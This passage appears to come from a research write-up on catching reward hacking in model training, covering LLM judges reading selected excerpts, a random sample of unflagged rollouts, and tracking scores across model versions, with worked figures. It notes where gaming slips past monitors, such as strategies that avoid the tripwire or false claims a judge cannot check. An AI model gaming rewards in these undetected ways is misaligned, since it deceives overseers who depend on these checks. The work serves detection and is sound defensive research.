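The judge can catch gaming only in the outputs it receives. In the GPU experiments by Hari and colleagues, the hardware speed limit flagged few kernels, so a judge that read only those would have missed most of the gaming. *RH-Detect* tests a similar setup, in which one model selects suspicious excerpts for another to judge. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.958 when it selected its own excerpts and 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano selected them.

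Shihab and colleagues cut average overhead from 8.3% to 4.2% by skipping the most computationally intensive detectors whenever the system's confidence about an episode was already high. If that confidence comes from statistics that take little compute, however, the system may skip those detectors on episodes where the gaming looks ordinary on the surface.

The team should therefore also send the judge a random sample of unflagged rollouts. If its budget covers 2,000 rollouts, it can add 911 to the 1,089 flagged ones. If another 100 rollouts involve a strategy that doesn't affect the tripwire, on average about one of them will be flagged by chance and about one will be in the random sample. There is a 15% chance that the judge will receive none of them, and one or two real cases would be easy to overlook among its false flags. If the strategy spreads to 1,000 rollouts, the judge will receive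 about 19.

TRACE can also track the average score of a random sample from one saved version of the model to the next. Using 200 rollouts with 25 forced answers each would require 5,000 short answers per version. If honest and copied answers score 0.275 and 0.975, as in the example above, copying in 30% of rollouts would raise the average by 0.21. Copying in 1% would raise it by only 0.007, far too little to notice in a sample of 200.

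When gamed output differs from legitimate output only in meaning, a judge can miss the gaming even after reading it. A judge that lacks a person's date of birth has no basis for flagging a plausible false one, and reading more rollouts won't help. The team has to check some claims against an independent record or ask someone who knows the subject.
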